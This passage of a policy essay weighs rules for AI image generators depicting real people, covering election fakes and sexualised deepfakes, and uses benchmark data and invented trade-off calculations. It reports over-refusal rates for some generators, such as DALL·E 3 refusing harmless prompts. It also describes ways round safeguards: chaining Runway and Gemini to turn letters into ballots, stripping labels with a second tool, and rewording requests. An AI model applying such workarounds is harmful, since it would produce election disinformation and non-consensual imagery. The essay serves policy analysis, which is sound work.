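Ahmed's testers also found that companies' tools sometimes altered a request instead of refusing it. When they asked Runway for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it drew the scene with ordinary letters. The testers then uploaded that picture to Gemini and asked it to replace the letters with ballots, and it did. A user could try to remove a label in the same way, by uploading a labeled picture of a politician's arrest to another company's tool and asking for a copy without the label. Ahmed concludes that refusing outright may sometimes be better.

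The Brennan Center repeated its image tests in October 2026. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) report in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* that, of the companies behind the six generators, only OpenAI had made real improvements. ChatGPT now consistently answered election-fraud prompts with cartoons. When asked for the Homeland Security memo, the fast version drew a cartoon of it and the slower version refused, so OpenAI had dealt with the removable watermark by no longer making the realistic memo.

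Two of the others had become worse. Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text. Gemini's images were more realistic than in spring and had only an invisible watermark, no longer a visible one as well, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). The remaining tools had changed little, so Ahmed and Doyle's title overstates their results.

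Gemini's change also affects pictures of real people. Ian Weber had to crop a visible mark off the fake picture of Maduro. If the version tested in October had made the same picture, it would have had no visible mark. News agencies could still have exposed the fake with the invisible watermark, but people scrolling past would have had no warning unless the platform added one.

Grok's reply to the testers included the sentence "Election disinformation isn't listed in disallowed activities." A chatbot's description of its own rules is weak evidence of what they are, but this reply suggests that nobody had trained Grok to treat such requests as a problem.

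### Cartoon ballots and realistic candidates

A few days after the Brennan Center praised ChatGPT, NewsGuard reported that OpenAI's new generator made false, disparaging images of midterm candidates in 80% of cases. Both findings can be right, because the Brennan Center's prompts were about fraud (ballots, memos and raids) and NewsGuard's were about candidates. A company can train its system to draw cartoons whenever a request mentions tampering with ballots, but that training won't help when the request is for a candidate doing something embarrassing.

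In CCDH's 2024 test, ChatGPT blocked images of the candidates but made misleading pictures of voting. In an earlier NewsGuard test, OpenAI's older generator, DALL·E, made images that supported false news stories for only 2 of 20 prompts (10%), compared with 9 for Midjourney and 16 for Grok. OpenAI has since allowed images of public figures and become stricter about election fraud, and the later results are consistent with both changes. But the prompts differed from test to test, so it is unclear how much of OpenAI's increase from 10% to 80% came from the change in policy.

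OpenAI's own figures are far lower than NewsGuard's. In its tests of Images 2.5, 0.35% of prompts designed to produce forbidden political images succeeded. For a mixed category that includes "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people", the figure was 1.64%. Most of the gap must come from what each organisation counts as a failure. OpenAI assesses whether a picture carries a real risk of harm, as its own policies define it. If a user asked for a photograph of a candidate asleep during a debate, and the candidate was awake throughout, OpenAI's grader might consider the picture harmless. NewsGuard would count it as a failure if it supported a false claim about the candidate.

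Both standards are reasonable, OpenAI's for a company that wants to permit jokes and NewsGuard's for a voter who wants to know what the tool can do. Neither percentage measures how often the tool makes bad pictures in ordinary use, because both organisations were trying to get them. It would help if OpenAI published a sample of the political images its grader passed, so that outsiders could judge whether they would fool anyone.

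OpenAI enforces its rules on sexual images much more consistently. In the same tests, ChatGPT's system blocked 89.1% of the prompts for forbidden sexual images, returned something harmless for 10.4% and showed a forbidden image for 0.52%. With political prompts, it usually returned something harmless instead of blocking them. A system can usually detect sexual content from the picture alone, but it needs information about what a candidate has done to detect a false picture of them, and it may need information about how the user will present the picture to recognize satire.

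Neither the Tow Center nor the Brennan Center has reported whether a disclaimer in the request makes a system more likely to depict a real person. Researchers could easily test this by asking each generator for a picture of the same politician under arrest in three ways: with no mention of a label, with a promise to label the picture when posting it, and with a request for a label across the image. If the promise alone led to more pictures, the system's output would depend on an assurance it cannot check. They could then ask for each labelled picture again without its label, as the Brennan Center's testers did with the memo.

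## Which rule makes the fewest serious mistakes?

Any rule about depicting real people will sometimes make an AI system refuse a picture that somebody had good reason to want, and sometimes let it make one that hurts somebody. A company can choose which mistake its system makes more often.

### Eight requests

The table applies the four rules to eight requests. In each request, the user wants a realistic result and nobody depicted has given verified permission. "Lost" means the rule blocks something valuable, "harm" means it allows something harmful, and "right" means it does neither.

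| Request | Blanket refusal | Consent rule | Context rule | Label rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A sexual image of a classmate | Right | Right | Right | Harm, wherever the law has a gap |
| A head of state in an absurd costume | Lost | Lost | Right | Right |
| A candidate taking a bribe that nobody offered | Right | Right | Right | Harm |
| A user's family photograph, retouched | Lost | Lost, unless every relative registers | Right | Right |
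| A dead scientist explaining a discovery to a class | Lost | Lost, unless the heirs agree | Right | Right |
| A celebrity endorsing a product they have never used | Right | Right | Right | Harm, wherever the law allows it |
| A news reconstruction of an event that nobody filmed | Lost | Lost, if anyone shown objects | Right, if the system can tell it from a fake | Right |
| A private person shown drunk "as a joke" | Right | Right | Harm, if the system accepts the excuse | Harm |

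Blanket refusal blocks every harmful picture on this list, but it also blocks four valuable ones. The label rule allows those four, along with four harmful ones. The consent rule makes nearly the same mistakes as blanket refusal here, because none of the people depicted has agreed. It would do better if someone had, for example if the celebrity really had signed an advertising contract.

The context rule looks best partly because its results in the table are for a system that applies it well. In its two doubtful cases, the system has to judge something that the picture doesn't show. A broadcaster's reconstruction of a minister at a closed meeting may look exactly like a fabrication, and the system can't ask witnesses what happened. It also can't tell whether the friend shown drunk will find the picture funny. A company could solve the second problem by having the system refuse humiliating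 pictures of private people even when the user calls them jokes. The system would then refuse some pictures that their subjects would have enjoyed, but that is a smaller mistake than humiliating someone.

Half of these requests are harmful. The share in real use is probably much lower, so wrongful refusals matter more than the table shows.

### How bad is one harmful image?

Suppose a system receives 1,000 requests for realistic pictures of real people, and 50 of them are harmful. A context rule stops 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 10% of the legitimate ones. Verified permission comes with 300 of the legitimate requests and none of the harmful ones. These numbers are invented.

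| Rule | Harmful images made | Legitimate requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blanket refusal | 0 | 950 |
| Consent rule | 0 | 650 |
| Context rule | 5 | 95 |
| Label rule | 50, all labelled | 0 |

Compared with the context rule, blanket refusal stops 5 more harmful images and refuses 855 more legitimate ones. It is better than the context rule only if one harmful image is more than 171 times (855 ÷ 5) as bad as one lost legitimate image. The consent rule stops the same 5 harmful images but refuses only 555 more legitimate ones than the context rule, so it is better than the context rule if a harmful image is more than 111 times as bad. On these numbers, blanket refusal is never the best choice, because refusing people who have permission prevents no harm.

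The context rule is better than the label rule unless harmful images are fairly mild. If labels removed a sixth of the harm, the rough estimate for false belief, the 50 labelled images would do as much harm as about 42 unlabelled ones. The context rule would prevent most of that harm, but it would wrongly refuse 95 legitimate images. The context rule would therefore be better if one harmful image were more than about 2.6 times as bad as one wrongly refused.

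People will disagree about where real images fall on this scale. Refusing to make a picture of a president dressed as a lobster does little harm, especially if the system offers a cartoon instead. A convincing fake video of a candidate taking a bribe, released two days before an election, could easily do more harm than thousands of such refusals. The calculation treats all harmful images as equally bad, so it understates the case for strictness if the five that get through include the worst ones.

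It also overstates how well both rules would work. Generators don't recognise every real person they depict, so a blanket refusal would miss some. If two of the 50 harmful images got past it, it would stop only three more than the context rule, and the break-even point would rise to 285. The context rule's 90% applies to a single attempt, but people can try again. If each new wording had an independent 10% chance of success, someone who tried seven times would have about an even chance of getting the image.

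### Why sexual images are different

With these error rates, the break-even point between the context rule and blanket refusal is nine times the ratio of legitimate to harmful requests. The example has 19 legitimate requests for every harmful one, so the break-even point is 171. If half the requests were harmful, it would be nine.

The share of legitimate requests is even lower for sexual images. In 57 of the 1,526 Grok cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, the user claimed to be the person shown. If all 57 told the truth and nobody else had permission, about 37 in every 1,000 such requests were legitimate. A context rule with the same error rates would allow 96 of the 963 harmful requests. A flat ban would stop those 96 but also refuse 33 legitimate requests that the context rule would allow. The ban would therefore be better if allowing a harmful image was at least about a third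 as bad as refusing a legitimate one, and hardly anyone would rate a sexualised deepfake as less harmful than that.

A service could still accommodate the 37 by letting adults register and verify their own faces. There is no such group for sexual images of children, so banning those images has no such drawback.

Pictures of real politicians committing made-up crimes probably fall in between. Some people want them for satire or crime fiction, but a far larger share of these requests is likely to be harmful than of requests for politicians in silly costumes. This is a reason to set a separate rule for each kind of picture.

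### How often generators refuse harmless requests

*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports measured error rates for image editors from Google, OpenAI and others. Its test set, *EditSafetyBench*, pairs each of 660 images with nine editing instructions. Google's editor blocked 87.1% of the requests with harmful instructions and 14.0% of those with harmless ones. OpenAI's blocked 81.6% and 11.5%. Replacing the invented rates of 90% and 10% with these lowers the break-even point from 171 to about 127 for Google's editor and 91 for OpenAI's.

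These figures cover 11 kinds of risk, including violence and spam, and come from older or smaller models than the companies' best. The harmless requests also involved pictures on sensitive themes. When Yang and colleagues tried ordinary photographs instead, the share of requests that the Google editor wrongly blocked fell to 3.6%.

Both editors' responses depended more on the wording of a request than on the picture. Given a harmful image, they accepted neutral edits, such as improving its quality, almost as often (about 76% to 78% of the time) as requests to hide or anonymise the sensitive part (about 80%). *VisualErase* (2026) includes only one test involving a real person, a September 2026 request for a GPT-based image service to make Taylor Swift unrecognisable in a photograph. The service's filter rejected the result.

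Older systems refused far more. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five image generators with harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. DALL·E 3 refused 51.7% of them when used through ChatGPT. In the category about individuals' private information, which included a request to draw James Bond's driving record, it refused 88%. Through OpenAI's developer interface, it refused only 7.5% of the prompts in that category, so most of these refusals seem to have come from ChatGPT's stricter checks.

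The generators that handled harmful prompts most safely also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would be a perfect match). But stricter generators were not always better at telling the two apart. Among prompts about illegal activities, ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless ones and 67% of the harmful ones. It refused a video game scene about planning heroin-smuggling routes but accepted a realistic version. Cheng and colleagues chose prompts that were likely to provoke refusals, so their figures are a poor guide to everyday use. On prompts meant to resemble everyday use, OpenAI's later generator refused under 1% of acceptable requests.

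The invented catch rate of 90% may be the weaker assumption. *FVH-Bench* (2026) tested eleven generators with requests for images that look harmless but help someone do harm. The generators refused an average of 2.45% of these requests, and the strictest, GPT Image 2, refused only 5.38%. A fake bribe is closer to this kind of image than to pornography, because nothing in the picture looks forbidden. If a context rule did no better than GPT Image 2, it would let through about 47 of the 50 harmful requests, and the break-even point would fall to about 20, even if the rule never refused a legitimate request. Better checks seem possible, since the benchmark's own detector caught 90.8% of such images after generation.

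### Firm rules or judgement?

An AI system can follow a firm rule and refuse every request for a certain kind of picture, or it can use judgement and weigh the purpose and circumstances of each request. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, compares the two approaches in the constitution it published for its models in January 2026. It says clear rules have four advantages: people know in advance what will happen, violations are easier to spot, nobody has to trust the good sense of whoever follows the rule, and the model is harder to manipulate.

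If an AI system has a firm rule against sexualised deepfakes, a user gains nothing by typing "she's my girlfriend and she's fine with it", and the system doesn't have to guess whether this is true. Outsiders can also test whether the system follows the rule by sending it a request. Testing its judgement is harder, because they first have to agree on what good judgement would have been.

Anthropic nevertheless prefers judgement for most decisions, because rules can work badly in unforeseen situations. It keeps firm rules for a few especially high-stakes kinds of behaviour. Anthropic's constitution covers Claude's conduct in general, so applying its reasoning to image generators is an extrapolation.

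Joanne Jang of OpenAI argued for judgement about images in particular. Before the change in 2025, OpenAI's model refused to make a person in a picture look heavier or make their eyes look more Asian. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Jang wrote that such refusals implied something was offensive about being heavy or looking Asian. A refusal can therefore insult people, a harm that counting refused requests doesn't measure. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) also supported the change and singled out Jang's view that lab employees shouldn't decide what other people may create.

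Even Jang wanted stronger protections for people under 18. On the other side, *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, supports a ban on non-consensual sexualised images of identifiable people, whether or not they are made with AI, but doesn't ask for a ban on every depiction. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about pictures such as the candidate's bribe, where the harm can be serious but a satirist may have a good reason to ask for one.

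A firm rule depends on its wording. After xAI banned "revealing clothing such as bikinis", Grok put women in leotards. A broader ban on "sexualised" pictures would cover leotards, but somebody would have to judge what counts as sexualised, and Fontana and her colleagues sometimes couldn't agree. Still, judging what a picture shows is easier than judging why someone wants it. A company could apply the same approach to politics by refusing to make photorealistic pictures of a real person committing an invented crime, whatever the user's reason. This would prevent some news reconstructions and satire, but users would know what to expect.

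### "They'll just use another tool"

The calculation assumes that a refused image is never made. Critics of refusal can reply that the user will go elsewhere. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the company's filters. Less technical users can visit a website. In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, found 181 sites that turn uploaded photographs of real people into sexual images, some for as little as $1 an image (*Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem*, 2026). Together the sites had about 40 million visitors a month.

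People have often moved to another service when one closed. Reddit removed its deepfakes forum in February 2018, and Mr. Deepfakes opened just over a week later, according to NYU Tandon's *Studying the online deepfake community*. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports that users moved about 5,000 models of real people to another site, Hugging Face, after Civitai banned such models in 2025. Researchers had counted nearly 35,000 such models since late 2022, mostly on public marketplaces like Civitai, so many may not have reappeared in public.

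The most detailed study of such a closure is *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). Mr. Deepfakes shut down on 5 May 2025, a week after the US House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The researchers tracked three other sites that hosted sexualised deepfakes. They estimated what would have happened otherwise by combining trends from each site's other pornographic sections into a comparison that had closely matched the deepfake section beforehand.

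| Site and section | Weekly posts compared with the estimate |
| --- | --- |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 more |
| Website A, deepfakes | 737 more |
| Website B, AI-generated | 103 more |
| Website B, fakes | No clear change |
| Website B, celebrities | No clear change |

In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section, 86.1% were requests for sexualised deepfakes, mostly of private people such as classmates and colleagues. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the closure and the new law mainly moved activity elsewhere.

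There are reasons to doubt that conclusion. Activity on Website A began to rise in mid-March, before either event, and 4chan was offline for 11 days in April. The increase also looks too large to have come only from former Mr. Deepfakes users, since that forum averaged about 134 posts a week over its seven years, less than a fifth of the increase on Website A alone. AI tools were also improving during 2025, which would have increased deepfakes but not the ordinary pornography in the comparison. The study shows that deepfakes kept growing after the closure, but they might have grown faster without it.

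Closing a forum also differs from making a generator refuse, because the forum's users keep their tools and need only a new place to post. After a refusal, people have to find another tool, and some may not bother.

### How much convenience matters

Nudify sites had existed for years before Grok began editing photographs in public replies. Yet when the researcher Genevieve Oh monitored Grok's account for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January 2026, it posted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Five other leading websites for such content averaged 79 an hour, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because Grok published everything it made for these users, while a nudify site's customers can keep their pictures private. But it suggests that many people who had never sought out a nudify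 site were willing to use a tool already in front of them.

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, using the history of image generators. OpenAI released DALL·E 2 in April 2022 with filters and ran it on its own computers. Four months later, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion for anyone to download, with a filter that users could easily switch off. The researchers know of no large-scale use of DALL·E 2 to make sexualised deepfakes of particular people, whereas versions of Stable Diffusion became common tools for making them. They conclude that obstacles reduce harm even when determined users can get around them.

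The same history could also support the view that refusal is futile. OpenAI's filters protected people from abuse through DALL·E 2, but abuse still surged once another company released a tool without effective safeguards. This is stronger evidence that a careless release increases abuse than that one careful company reduces the total. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found a similar jump in the number of downloadable models for making deepfakes in August 2024, the month the open-weight generator Flux came out.

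Grok's restrictions are the closest thing to a test of refusal. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that around the end of December, about half the images in a sample from Grok's public account showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January, after X had limited the feature to paying users, the share was below 10%. Requests also fell. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found over 428,000 posts between November and the end of March asking Grok to change a woman's appearance, most of them from the two weeks before 11 January. February had about 33,000 and March about 15,000.

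The novelty had also worn off by then, and the scandal may have deterred some people, so the restrictions weren't the only cause. Nobody seems to have measured how many users moved to Grok's private app or to nudify sites. Requiring payment alone was a weak barrier to the most persistent users. Ashley St. Clair, whose photographs users had turned into explicit images, told Fortune that many of the accounts targeting her were already paying subscribers.

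Refusal protects real people if some users give up, even if others find another tool. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot to undress a classmate, and 70 of them go to a nudify site when it refuses. The other 30 give up, which perhaps spares 30 classmates. In the calculation above, each refusal of a harmful request would count for only 30% as much. The break-even point for sexual images would rise from about a third to a little over one, so a ban would still be better if a sexualised deepfake were slightly worse than one lost legitimate picture.

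Forgers' ability to switch to another generator weakens the case for refusing political fakes even more. One convincing picture can reach millions of people, so it helps less if 30 out of 100 would-be forgers give up. Refusing may still help by delaying a fake. If Gemini had refused Ian Weber's request as news of Maduro's capture broke, the time spent finding another generator might have greatly reduced the fake picture's audience.
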